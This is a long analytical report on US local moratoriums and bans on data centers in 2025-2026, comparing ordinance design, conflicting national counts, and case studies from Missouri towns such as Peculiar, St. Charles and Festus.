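- Hillsboro, Oregon, defines "primary use" by numbers. A data center qualifies if it takes up more than 20 percent of a site's floor area or construction value, or more than 20 percent or 20 MW of its electrical capacity, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026).
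- Nashville's mayor set the limit at 20,000 square feet or 5 MW in an executive order, but the order also covers any facility that city planners judge to have substantial impacts, as NewsChannel 5 reported.
- Norman, Oklahoma, drafted a pause based on water. The City of Norman's *Ordinance No. 2526-70* covers data centers whose evaporative cooling would use more than 250,000 gallons of drinking water a day. A developer who chose another cooling system would be outside it, however much electricity the site drew.

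With a numerical limit, developers know whether a project is covered, but they can also design one to stay just under the limit. Nashville's planners can still restrict such a project, though this leaves everyone else less certain about which projects are covered. Little Rock's draft sets a high threshold for "hyperscale" data centers, but it also counts any data center with more than one principal building under common ownership on a single parcel, so two modest buildings would qualify.

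### What stops, and which projects are exempt

During Savannah's pause, city staff could not accept, process or approve applications for rezonings, special use permits, variances, site plans, or building and grading permits. The prohibition on accepting applications matters because developers could otherwise file during the pause and then argue that the old rules applied to them. DeKalb County, Georgia, guarded against this with separate prohibitions on accepting applications and on granting or denying permits. Many states also set deadlines for deciding on an application. Lordstown, Ohio, suspended those deadlines for the length of its moratorium, but Bommarito found such a clause in only 4 percent of texts. Without one, officials may have a legal duty to decide on an application that the moratorium forbids them to process.

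The freeze applies only to city decisions. The developer of the 300 MW campus described earlier could still buy land, negotiate with the electric utility and apply for state permits during a freeze in a city like Savannah. The draft expressly excludes electricity generation and distribution, to avoid a conflict with the state's utility regulator.

The rules for pending projects are the hardest part of a pause to write. Savannah would hold their applications until the pause ended and preserve their filing dates. Charlotte, North Carolina, was more generous. Deputy city manager Alyson Craig said any project with a full set of construction plans filed before the moratorium began would be exempt, according to Montes Lara (2026), in *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*. Such an exemption gives developers a reason to file plans quickly while the council is still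 deliberating.

Little Rock's draft would be much harder on developers. A project could continue only if it had a final permit or approval no longer open to appeal and the developer had then spent or committed substantial money in reliance on it. Payments for land options, legal fees and feasibility studies would generally not count. A developer who had spent two years and several million dollars preparing to build could still fail the test if no construction had begun.

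Denver's one-year moratorium on data centers, which the council passed unanimously in May 2026, exempts a CoreSite building already under construction but blocks two more that the company had planned next to it, according to Bhakta (2026) in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*.

A moratorium on new data centers does not cap the industry's electricity use if existing ones can still expand. Seattle paused new data centers after four companies asked about building five of them, with a combined demand of 369 MW, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. But the ordinance lets each of the roughly 30 smaller data centers already in the city grow by up to 20 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 20 MW, GeekWire reported. They almost certainly won't all grow that much, but if they did, they would add about 600 MW, well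 above the demand that prompted the pause.

Savannah's draft also allows individual exceptions, but few owners could meet the conditions. Among other things, an applicant would need clear and convincing evidence that the pause left the property with no economically viable use. A warehouse owner could hardly show this while free to rent the building for storage, and the city states in its findings that every owner keeps viable uses. The exception looks more like protection against a lawsuit than a way to get a data center approved.

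### How long a pause lasts and what the city must do

Savannah's pause would run for 155 days. The council could extend it once, by up to 60 days, but only by passing a new ordinance and finding that the study was unfinished and the pause was still necessary. The maximum would be 215 days, not counting any time when a court blocked enforcement.

Among the 154 texts for which Bommarito could find a number of days, the median was 365. State law explains many of the differences in length, so a longer pause does not necessarily reflect stronger opposition. Utah limits an initial moratorium to six months, and Salt Lake City and Logan each chose about six months. Oregon allows 120 days on some grounds, and Hillsboro and Woodburn adopted that length. Madison and Superior took the twelve months that Wisconsin permits. San Francisco was moving toward a 45-day pause in September 2026, according to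 Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), a digest of regulatory decisions. California's statute limits an initial pause to 45 days, but extensions can bring the total to two years.

In Memphis, the main dispute was over the moratorium's length. The city hosts several of Elon Musk's xAI data centers. Council member JB Smiley Jr. proposed a moratorium after learning on social media that the company was already building a fourth, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'*. The measure would have paused new approvals without affecting xAI's existing sites. The city's draft findings resembled Savannah's but also covered battery storage, vibration and demands on emergency services. Two weeks before the vote, a meeting on the issue led to protests, calls to police and a fistfight at City Hall, according to Gainor and Reiss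 (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*.

An 18-month pause failed on a 6-6 council vote on October 20. The council then passed a 135-day pause 7-5, so at least one member who had opposed the longer pause supported the shorter one. Counted from the vote, the 135-day pause ends in early March 2027, while the 18-month pause would have lasted until April 2028. The council met on November 9 to discuss data center legislation but held no votes on zoning.

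A 135-day moratorium may be too short. DeKalb County began a 100-day moratorium in July 2025, then extended it twice, to June 2026, while it worked on a system that sorts data centers into five tiers. Its experience supports the AI Now Institute's recommendation of at least 180 days, which is meant to give residents time to take part.

Savannah's study would cover the capacity of the city's water, sewer, power and road systems, where data centers should be allowed, what standards they should meet, and their effects on jobs, taxes and property values. That is a lot to cover in five months, and the clause ordering the study sets no intermediate deadlines. Charlotte was more specific, scheduling seven task force meetings and reserving the last 75 of its 150 days for proposing any changes to city rules, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

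Little Rock's draft would require a public hearing every six months, with the water and sewer utilities present to answer questions. Within 60 days, the city manager would also have to start publishing existing agreements and letters of intent between developers and the city or its utilities, except for legally confidential records. Because officials sign nondisclosure agreements and projects have code names, residents might value this access to information more than the pause itself.

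Most texts require much less. Bommarito found that 43 percent cite water as a concern but only 13 percent contain a clause on assessing it. For energy, the figures are 49 and 9 percent. About 65 percent state an intention to study the data centers or other projects they pause. A council can do this work without being required to, but a resident often could not tell from the text what the council had promised to find out.

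### Pausing before anyone applies

Some councils act in response to a specific proposal. In McDonald, Ohio, the village council passed a one-year emergency moratorium the day after a company presented plans for eight to twelve data center buildings at a former steel mill. Others act without a pending proposal. Boise had no applications for mega data centers when it adopted its pause.

Strisker listed nine local moratoriums approved in one week of September 2026, including those in McDonald and Woodburn. In at least three of the nine places, officials said there were no applications or proposals. In a fourth, Manatee County, Florida, commissioners acted after neighboring DeSoto County approved a controversial project. One week is a small sample, but it suggests that pauses without a local project had become common by then.

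Data Center Watch gives several more examples from the summer. On June 30, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause, the first in the state to come before a proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after companies approached nearby communities. On August 10, Independence County, Arkansas, which had no specific project before it, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

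When a council acts early, no developer yet has a permit to defend, and none can easily argue that the council singled it out. Salt Lake City acted late. In response to a project in the Northpoint neighborhood, its council added a six-month moratorium to the agenda one day before the meeting and passed it 6-0 without a public hearing (Semerad (2026), in *A big Utah city bans data centers*). An existing agreement could still let the project proceed under the current zoning, according to Stevens (2026), in *Salt Lake City approves temporary data center pause*.

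The city council in Lansing, Michigan, passed a 182-day moratorium on data centers in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). The argument had started over a downtown data center proposed by the company Deep Green, which had already withdrawn its proposal in April.

An ordinance does not show whether anyone wanted to build. A moratorium in a county that no company had considered stops nothing, at least for now, but it can have the same wording as one that blocks a $10 billion campus. Independence County, for example, may have had little to offer a developer who needed a lot of water. A lack of applications doesn't prove a lack of interest, though, because developers often secure land and talk to utilities in confidence before they file anything. If a company dropped a site after reading about a new moratorium, the decision would not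 appear in the town's records. Measuring lost construction therefore requires evidence from companies as well as a count of moratoriums.

### Permanent bans and zoning limits

The table lists eight local measures by end date. It leaves out Boise's pause because Greenwood's report gives no end date for it.

| Place | Measure | Ends | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four-month pause on applications, August 2026 | December 2026 | Greenwood |
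| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause, October 2026 | Early March 2027, counted from the vote | Greenwood |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Pause on rezoning and building permit applications, extended November 2026 | June 30, 2027 | Greenwood |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18-month pause on new construction, June 2026 | End of December 2027 | Data Center Watch |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Moratorium, August 2026 | End of 2031 | Data Center Watch |
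| Groton, Connecticut | Ban above 12,500 square feet | No end date | AI Now Institute |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Ban on data center construction, September 2026 | No end date | Strisker |
| Prince William County, Virginia | Proposed end to by-right development, September 2026 | No end date | Strisker |

Independence County's moratorium lasts more than five years, so a company choosing sites for the current building boom would probably treat it as a ban. In Kentucky, Woodford County's governing board, called the fiscal court, unanimously passed a permanent ban, along with restrictions on landfills and large battery storage. Strisker describes the ban as the first of its kind in the state.

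Groton's ban is looser than the earlier pause, which applied to data centers of 5,000 square feet or more. Some small data centers that would have had to wait under the pause can now apply, but large ones are banned. A single hyperscale building can cover 250,000 square feet, twenty times Groton's limit.

A ban can also cover just one part of a city. Atlanta prohibits data centers in the zoning district around its Beltline, a ring of trails and parks, while other rules apply in the rest of the city.

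Prince William County shows what a county can do when state law gives it no power to pause data center projects. In September 2026, its planning commission recommended ending by-right data center development. The recommendation was advisory and did not change the rules. Neighboring Loudoun County had made a similar change in key industrial districts in March 2025, but it let applications it had accepted before February 2025 continue under the old rules. Under either county's approach, supervisors can still approve individual data centers.

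North Little Rock, Arkansas, also set conditions for data centers instead of halting them. Its council limited data center campuses to one type of industrial zone, required a conditional use permit and made developers show that they would not strain local water and electricity supplies. These rules don't expire as a moratorium does, though they attract less attention.

### When the pause runs out

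Most of the moratoriums are too recent to have an outcome. When Bommarito finished his survey in April 2026, active pauses were the largest group in his inventory. Those that had ended were mostly short and early, and many of his examples come from Georgia, so they may not predict what happens to an 18-month pause in New Mexico.

Several pauses led to permanent rules. Social Circle, Georgia, adopted a 90-day moratorium in September 2025, extended it once and replaced it in January 2026 with a requirement for special use permits. Coweta County, where a developer had proposed a campus worth about $17 billion, replaced its 180-day pause with a data center ordinance in December 2025. Mason, Michigan, created a zoning district for technology less than five weeks into its 90-day pause. White County, Indiana, followed its moratorium with unusually detailed rules. Operators may test generators only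 between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., and nearby homeowners get a 20-year guarantee on the value of their property.

Other pauses seem to have lapsed. Douglas County and Troup County, both in Georgia, adopted 90-day moratoriums in 2025, and Bommarito found no replacement rules for either. Troup County adopted its moratorium in response to a proposed $9.7 billion campus that would draw nearly 600 MW. If the county added no rules, the moratorium delayed that developer by about three months. But failing to find rules is weak evidence that none exist, since small counties do not always put their ordinances online.

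Extensions are common too. Bommarito recorded 17 among the 98 texts in his smaller sample. Edmond's council voted 5-0 on November 9, 2026, to extend its pause into the following summer so it could keep studying possible rules. The same night, Marshalltown's council, with about a month of its moratorium left, spent more than three hours on its proposed zoning rules and sent part of them back to the planning commission.

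A council may extend a moratorium because the subject is hard or because it would rather not decide, and the text of the extension seldom shows which. In Reno, Nevada, a council member who moved to extend the city's moratorium by more than a year denied that it was a delaying tactic. A colleague, Naomi Duerr, said she did not want rules that covered only minor issues, Missoula Current reported. Duerr and the mayor, who also argued for comprehensive rules, were due to leave office after the November election, so their successors would have to finish the work.

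Some limits on extensions come from the state. In June 2026, the council in Logan, Utah, considered a 180-day moratorium that could last longer if the new ordinance was already moving through review (Logan Municipal Council minutes, 2026). Hillsboro's moratorium was due to expire on November 24, 2026, with a possible six-month extension (City of Hillsboro, *Data Centers in Hillsboro*, 2026).

A pause that ends in new rules can also make construction easier, because developers then know what the county will accept. Logan County, Colorado, lifted its moratorium in early 2026 after adopting regulations for data centers, battery storage and large solar farms. County officials then expected a proposal for a data center worth as much as $15 billion, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*.

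## How many local governments have acted

Published counts of local data center restrictions in the summer of 2026 ranged from 54 to nearly 700. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) notes that there is no central record of them. Each total depends on where its compilers looked, when they stopped and what they chose to count.

The low figures are mostly old or incomplete. On July 28, Brookings wrote that at least 100 localities had approved moratoriums, but it cited no source. Columbia Law School gave the same figure, citing an online tracker, in a post whose latest example is from March. On July 29, the Bipartisan Policy Center put the number at 54, citing S&P Global.

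In August the National League of Cities, which represents city governments, released a tracker listing 76 places that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The League very likely missed many others, because a Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 local governments with approved moratoriums in Georgia alone, about half the League's national total. The League's tracker also listed just three permanent bans and left out San Marcos, Texas, where the council banned data centers in every zoning district in June.

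For *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, the technology news site The Information reviewed thousands of legal documents and local news reports and counted more than 500 temporary and permanent bans active at the start of August. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* and Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers* repeated the figure, so all three articles rely on the same count. The word "bans" is misleading, since Brookings and Aton both describe most of the local measures as pauses.

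By late June, The Information had found more than 300 bans and separately counted more than 75 places still considering one. It recorded more than 150 new bans in July, which makes about 450. The remaining 50 or so in its total were probably older measures it had missed earlier, though the figures are rounded.

Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) is a Scripps News report published on October 7. Its summary counts towns, cities and counties that have passed a moratorium or ban, but gives no source for the number. The total may be lower than The Information's from two months earlier because the two counts use different units. The difference doesn't mean that pauses were ending. For example, Rio Grande County, Colorado, passed a one-year moratorium and a separate ban on hyperscale data centers in the same action, which makes two measures but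 one community.

### Taking out proposals and zoning rules

*Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026), an analysis for the rural news site The Daily Yonder, gives the highest figure, "nearly 700 bans". It uses a spreadsheet kept by the FracTracker Alliance, which maps oil, gas, petrochemical and data center development. But the spreadsheet also includes zoning updates, other protective ordinances and measures that have not been enacted.

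Local governments had enacted 84 percent of the measures by August. If the total is 700, that makes about 588, and the other 112 were proposals or had failed. The published shares don't separate zoning updates from pauses, so 588 is an upper limit on bans and moratoriums. The distinction matters because developers can design around many rules on setbacks, noise and water, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*. The same article cites a separate Heatmap count of more than 530 local moratoriums and restrictive ordinances in 42 states. Heatmap's count was just over 60 when it published *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* earlier in the year.

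Counting proposals inflates some totals much more than it does FracTracker's. GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings, announced in September that 632 jurisdictions had "hit pause". *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) shows that 270 of them had adopted a moratorium and 25 had extended one, for a total of 295, or 47 percent. Most of the rest had introduced an ordinance or asked staff to study one. Such proposals can fail, and GatherGov recorded nine outright rejections in 2026, including one in Little Rock. The total of 295 is probably too low for the whole country because it covers only activity since January in the places whose meetings the company monitors.

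In April, a website called the U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker listed 69 jurisdictions. Deseret News (2026) reported that all 69 had active moratoriums, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* counts only 50 active pauses and four permanent bans. The other 15 were proposals, places exploring the idea or pauses that had expired.

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), an academic paper, gives the most useful breakdown, using a later version of Bommarito's inventory. In April that inventory had 222 entries, 148 of them in force, and covered solar, wind, battery and cryptocurrency projects as well as data centers. Miklian kept only the data center measures and removed 14 that were still pending. That left 603 restrictions, 534 of them adopted in 2026. Of the 603, 548 were in force (502 active and 46 extended), 30 had been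 replaced by other rules, 19 had expired, and local governments had rescinded six.

Miklian's data also have problems. The compilers had flagged 234 of the 603 records for a source check, but even if all of those were wrong, 369 would remain, more than three times the Brookings figure. The paper's stated period runs through October, but its reference list gives an access date of September 6, and the systematic search for measures ended in July, so it probably misses many of the autumn's moratoriums.

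| Published figure | Counted by, and date in 2026 | Unit | Proposals included? | Zoning rules included? | Bans and moratoriums in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 100 | Brookings, no source named, July 28 | Localities that approved a moratorium | No | No | At least 100 |
| More than 500 | The Information, start of August | Temporary or permanent bans | No | No | More than 500 |
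| More than 530 | Heatmap, cited by The Next Web, August | Restrictive local laws | No | Yes | No breakdown |
| Nearly 700 | FracTracker, cited by Tilton, August | Measures | Yes, up to 16 percent | Yes | At most about 588 |
| 632 | GatherGov (Adhikari), September 10 | Jurisdictions | Yes, more than half | No | About 295 |
| Nearly 500 | Denver7, October 7 | Towns, cities and counties | No | No | Nearly 500, less any that have ended |
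| 603 | Miklian, October | Restrictions | No | Possibly some | At most 548 |

The Information and Bommarito compiled their lists separately and reached similar totals, so the best estimate is that 500 to 550 local bans and moratoriums were in force by the end of summer, most of them temporary. The number has very likely grown since.

That is a little over 1 percent of the country's nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. The restrictions Miklian counted are spread over 445 counties, about one in seven, but often only one city or township within the county has acted. Even a pause adopted by a county government may not cover the whole county. Larimer County, Colorado, for example, can zone only the land outside its cities and towns. In June, The Information estimated that the 300 bans it had found covered more than 80,000 square miles and 20 million people, or roughly 6 percent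 of the US population.

### Metropolitan restrictions, rural projects

Only 25 percent of the measures on FracTracker's list are in rural areas, while about two-thirds of planned data centers are, according to Tilton. By these figures, most restrictions are outside the rural areas where most new data centers are planned.

Rural proposals seem to be enacted about as often as metropolitan ones. Rural governments proposed about a quarter of the 700 measures, or 175, and had enacted 151 of them (86 percent). Metropolitan governments had enacted about 437 of the other 525 (83 percent). The gap therefore comes from how few rural governments take up a measure, unless the spreadsheet's compilers missed many failed rural proposals.

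Tilton's main explanation is that metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for decades, while large AI campuses are only now spreading into the countryside, so rural policy may be lagging. She also thinks rural residents find it harder to organize because many have little local news and developers reveal little about their plans. In June, 129 of the 474 Facebook groups opposing data centers (27 percent) were rural, close to the rural share of the restrictions. She warns that it is too early to know whether such groups lead to local policy.

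Miklian's data partly support the point about news. By the month a project first appeared in his records, journalists had reported on it in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets and 40 percent of counties with fewer. But over the following five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of 82 without it. Residents with more local news may hear about a data center earlier, but there is no sign in these small samples that their governments are more likely to restrict it.

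Rural counties have only about 14 percent of the country's population, so they have more than their share of the restrictions relative to population. The Daily Yonder also classifies whole counties as rural or metropolitan, so some of the "metropolitan" restrictions may well protect farmland. Palo, Iowa, the small town where Google plans to build, counts as metropolitan because it is in the same county as Cedar Rapids.

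Weak county powers, as in Texas, probably hold down the rural count as well.

### Do local governments act because their state has not?

Aton wrote in August that local officials were seizing "the regulatory initiative from statehouses". If state inaction drives local restrictions, they should be more common in states without statewide rules. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. Miklian tests whether restrictions follow project announcements and spread between counties. Some of his models compare only counties in the same state and month, so they cannot be used to compare states with and without statewide rules.

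A simple comparison would not reveal much. Heatmap found restrictive local laws in 42 states, leaving only eight without any. Only New York and Texas had statewide halts, too few to show a pattern.

By GatherGov's count, Georgia had the most jurisdictions in a formal moratorium process, with 45, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. Georgia fits the claim that local governments are acting where states have not, since its statewide moratorium bill had not moved past introduction by June. New Jersey fits it poorly because the state passed three electricity laws, but those laws don't regulate land use. The governor also signed them in July, and GatherGov counted from January, so many of the 33 local processes may have started before the laws were signed.

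Raw counts also tend to be higher in states with many local governments. Thirty-three is a small share of New Jersey's more than 560 municipalities, but it would be nearly every city and county in Nevada.

Researchers at Caltech found similar public support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, yet 12 Michigan counties had a ban and only one Texas county did. The weak legal powers of Texas counties might explain the difference, since public opinion can't. A state that hasn't restricted data centers can still have few local restrictions if its counties lack the power to adopt them.

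The number of proposed projects is another confounder. Miklian found restrictions in 27 percent of counties with a recorded data center project and 10 percent of those without one. In an average month, about 0.1 percent of counties adopted their first restriction, but the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months beginning with a project announcement. Councils seem to respond to a developer's announcement, which may have nothing to do with what the legislature did that year. But 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no recorded project, so announcements don't explain all the restrictions either.

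Some of those places were copying others. In 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions where GatherGov found discussion of a moratorium, the meeting records refer directly to another place's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. In Florida, discussion spread from almost no jurisdictions to 37 within months, many of them in neighboring counties. A state's action, and not only its inaction, can also influence local debate. Residents of Ottawa, Kansas, cited New York's statewide pause when they spoke to their own officials.

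Colorado is the best individual case. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in June that cities and counties there were acting partly because both of the state's data center bills had failed. Wilson (2026), in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*, also found state inaction among the public's complaints. But Larimer County extended its moratorium on February 9, while the legislature was still in session and before anyone had applied to build there. Other Colorado governments faced the same inaction but welcomed the industry. In August, Douglas County approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center in Parker, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026).

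Seattle took up a moratorium on data centers after Washington State's legislature failed to pass a data center bill in March. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) presented this as an example of local governments acting where state efforts had stalled. The bill would have made data centers pay their own grid costs, reduce their power use when required and publish sustainability reports. It would not have stopped the five data centers that companies wanted to build in Seattle, so the city might have wanted a pause even if the bill had passed.

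For now, the claim that local governments act because states have not rests on cases like these. Comparing New York with neighboring states would test it properly. If state inaction drives local moratoriums, New York's towns should have adopted fewer than towns in those states after the governor's July 14 order. But the order does not affect local permits, so a town worried about noise or farmland still has a reason to adopt its own moratorium.

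## Case reports from towns and counties

Reports from individual places can help show why a council acted and whether a developer left as a result, which a count of moratoriums can't, because they give the order of events, including who applied, who objected, which body voted and what the company did next. They are a poor guide to how often any of this happens, since reporters tend to cover the meetings with crowds and police, while a county that quietly approves a data center may get no attention outside its own newspaper.

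Missouri's cases are the most useful because its towns reached very different decisions under the same state law. The headline about local officials stopping data centers also came from Missouri.

### What the Columbia Missourian reported

The Missourian's report first appeared in early June 2026 as *'They're already here'*, which States Newsroom republished. This version describes communities left with "failed legislation, hastily called moratoriums and divisive local elections". In a version published almost three weeks later, Sewell and Quinn wrote of local officials stopping data centers "altogether".

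The Missouri evidence comes mainly from four places. Peculiar and St. Charles kept data centers out. In the other two, local officials helped the industry and residents tried to stop it. The Festus council approved a data center, and council members in Independence, a suburb of Kansas City, approved tax breaks for a data center company. Voters in both places then removed some of those members. The Missourian's reporters found at least 14 data centers in development across the state. "Altogether" is accurate for Peculiar and St. Charles but much too strong for Missouri as a whole.

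Peculiar refused its project in October 2024 and St. Charles adopted its moratorium in August 2025, both before Missouri's data center bills died in May 2026, so neither council was reacting to the legislature's failure to pass them. State representative Marty Joe Murray, a St. Louis Democrat, said public meetings about data centers in his city had inspired his own bill. The towns may still have acted because Missouri had no rules on where data centers could go, but a council can want to refuse a project whether or not such rules exist.

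More Missouri communities passed moratoriums after the legislative session ended, according to *Missouri lawmakers passed nothing on data centers* (Kellogg, 2026). In September, protesters filled the state Capitol to demand a statewide freeze, while Governor Mike Kehoe kept promoting the industry (Kellogg, *Data center protesters fill Missouri Capitol demanding a statewide construction freeze*, 2026).

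### Peculiar refuses a 500-acre campus

Peculiar is a town of about 3,000 people, 40 minutes from Kansas City. In 2024 Diode Ventures wanted to build a 500-acre data center campus there. Opponents started a Facebook page, put up yard signs reading "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar" and spoke at meetings of the Board of Aldermen, the town's council. They worried about water rates, traffic, noise, light and the loss of small-town life. In October all six aldermen voted against the project.

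Iowa Public Radio describes the vote as a refusal to rezone the land. According to a Data Center Dynamics headline from that month, which the station cites, officials removed data centers from the town's ordinance, blocking a $1.5 billion project. Either would be a legislative decision about land use, the kind that courts are least likely to overturn. The state played no visible part. Missouri's law on electricity rates for very large users came the following year and would not have addressed most of the residents' complaints.

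Some residents of Peculiar did not oppose growth. Glenn Yoakum, who runs a farm feed store there, thought progress would come regardless and that the town should at least get a good deal from it.

Although the officials gave the opponents what they wanted, the mayor and the city administrator resigned over the hostility. Alderman Zach Poland told the Missourian that the opposition had been "vicious" and that he was too exhausted to run again. He now advises officials who face a data center proposal to say early that they are neutral and that nothing has been decided. His experience suggests that the anger can start well before a vote, when residents suspect that the council has already decided.

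### St. Charles: a withdrawn application, a pause and a ban

The St. Charles project would have put up to five buildings on 440 acres off Highway 370, at a cost of about $1 billion. It needed a conditional use permit from the city, according to KMOX's *Developer of St. Charles data center withdraws conditional use permit*. The developer, CRG, the real estate arm of the construction company Clayco, would not name the company that would use the site.

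On August 14, 2025, residents in red shirts filled an open house about the project. One of them, Chad Coleman, lived about 600 feet from the site and had a photo of it under floodwater. Others worried about their drinking water, electricity prices and property values (KCUR, *Angry Missouri residents question secretive data center*, 2025). The company's lawyer, Korb Maxwell, promised tax revenue and construction jobs, and a regional business group said that future jobs would depend on this kind of infrastructure. GRHA, a wetlands conservation group, reports that the Missouri Department of Conservation was concerned that the site was next to a wetland area near where the Missouri and Mississippi rivers meet.

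CRG withdrew its application late on August 18, 2025, the day before the council planned to vote. On August 22, the council held a special session and unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on applications to establish or expand data centers, with all ten members as sponsors (Grumke 2025, *Outrage over secretive Missouri data center pushes city to ban new applications*). Grumke's report appeared the day after the vote in 2025, so Iowa Public Radio's date of August 2026 must be an error.

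The council never voted on the data center itself. Opposition persuaded the developer, CRG, to withdraw the $1 billion project before the moratorium passed. The moratorium then kept CRG from returning with the revised proposal it had promised.

St. Charles Mayor Dan Borgmeyer had wanted the project. He said he would "love to have the $9 million a year" in tax revenue, but the public did not want a data center and he was supporting their wishes. He also noted that the city's casino brings in about as much. St. Charles could afford to refuse more easily than a town with no other large taxpayer.

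On May 19, 2026, three months before the moratorium would have expired, the St. Charles council voted 7-1 to ban large data centers permanently. The ban exempts small server rooms in hospitals, colleges and offices, according to Audacy's *Measure to permanently ban large data centers in St. Charles approved*. Missouri's legislature had ended its session four days earlier without passing any of the data center bills. That timing is consistent with towns acting because the state had not. But residents had been organizing for almost a year, partly because the mayor's family had ties to the land, and the council would have had to decide by August what came after the moratorium anyway.

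### Festus: voters remove the council members, but the project survives

After failing in St. Charles, CRG took a data center proposal to Festus, a town of just under 14,000 people south of St. Louis. Festus had already started writing rules. In October 2025 its building and planning director, Mark Harris, said the city had no applications or proposals, but data centers did not fit anywhere in its zoning code and he did not want it to be caught unprepared. The planning commission voted 6-0 to recommend regulations, according to Leader Publications, a local newspaper group.

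By March 2026, the town was considering a $6 billion project on about 360 acres. On March 30, the council met in the high school gym and voted 6-2 for an ordinance setting the terms on which CRG could build. KRPS (2026) reported that about 25 people had five minutes each to comment, amid jeers and curses. It also reported that the ordinance requires CRG to pay for upgrades to water, sewage and streets.

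Eight days later, on April 7, every council member up for reelection lost, which changed half of the eight seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Backlash Over $6B Data Center Flips Festus City Council* (2026). The winners had campaigned on transparency and against the data center. Two days after the election, residents sued the city. Their complaints included private meetings that should have been public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Small Missouri town ousts half its city council*.

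Opponents also gathered petitions to recall Mayor Sam Richards and three of the remaining councilmen. On June 8 the council refused, by 4-3 votes, to call those elections, Carbery reported in *Festus City Council derails recalls*. The motions would have passed if all four new members had supported them, so at least one must have voted no or been absent. A judge dismissed the recall lawsuit on August 31, according to Carbery's *Festus council recall suit dismissed*.

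CRG meanwhile continued to pursue the project. In late June it showed the council a new design with wider setbacks, landscaped banks of earth and closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water. CRG (2026) called the plan "meaningfully smaller" than the ordinance allows. That may be a concession, but CRG may never have intended to build the maximum. In July the company's president hoped to start construction in November, according to Carbery's *CRG hopes to begin data center work in November*.

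The new members could not easily reverse the approval because they held four of eight seats, another seat stayed empty until late October, and the ordinance was already law. In August the mayor had no plans to put a moratorium on the agenda, Carbery reported in *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*. In October the data center was still a proposal, and a hearing in the residents' lawsuit was set for December 10, Carbery reported in *Data center summary judgment hearing set*.

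St. Charles and Festus had the same developer, the same state laws and similar crowds. In St. Charles, opponents forced the developer to withdraw before the council voted. In Festus, the council approved the project, and the election a week later came too late to stop it. A town can keep a data center out much more easily before approving it, which helps explain why so many councils now adopt pauses before anyone applies.

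### The part played by nondisclosure agreements

Developers ask both landowners and officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which someone receives information on condition of keeping it secret. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a Kentucky case in which a man who said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" offered to buy a family's farm but would not name the company or himself. The owner, Grosser, refused to sign the NDA he brought. Under its terms, Grosser would have learned roughly the project's purpose, size and timing, but could not have discussed the details with anyone else. The company's name would have stayed secret until the company announced it.

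The agreements in St. Charles were with Spark Innovations. Reporters at St. Louis Public Radio obtained them under Missouri's open records law and found that the company was also behind an Arkansas data center that Google had confirmed as its own. Its manager was also an officer of other companies involved in Google projects. Google did not respond to the reporters, so the link rests on company filings, but these are strong evidence. The records show that the city's directors of economic development and engineering, neither of whom is elected, signed the agreements, according to KCUR's *Google linked to secretive Missouri data center that spurred protests* (2025). At the open house, Tim Kline, a farmer next to the site, had heard that "a lot of our elected officials" had signed. The mayor would not say who had, which left residents suspicious.

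Maxwell, the company's lawyer, said these projects are normally confidential until a company announces them, because the industry is "hypercompetitive". Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that companies and officials elsewhere argue they need confidentiality to protect trade secrets and negotiate freely. Borgmeyer agreed. He thought residents had overreacted and that "the NDA became the villain".

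This defense is reasonable while a company is comparing sites. A landowner who knows that Google is the buyer will probably ask for more money, and a rival could learn where Google plans to expand. The defense is weaker once the company has chosen a site and asked for a permit. In St. Charles, the data center's user was still secret five days before the council's scheduled vote, although residents needed the name to check the company's record on water and noise. City council member Justin Faust said the developer's representatives could not answer basic questions, and he cited this lack of transparency as a reason for the moratorium.

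Secrecy can also weaken the local government's bargaining position. In the report that Michigan Public carried, David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, said that companies control information to keep an advantage. A company that approaches several counties knows what each has offered, while officials who have signed NDAs can't easily share that information with each other. A search of public records in Louisiana turned up at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials.

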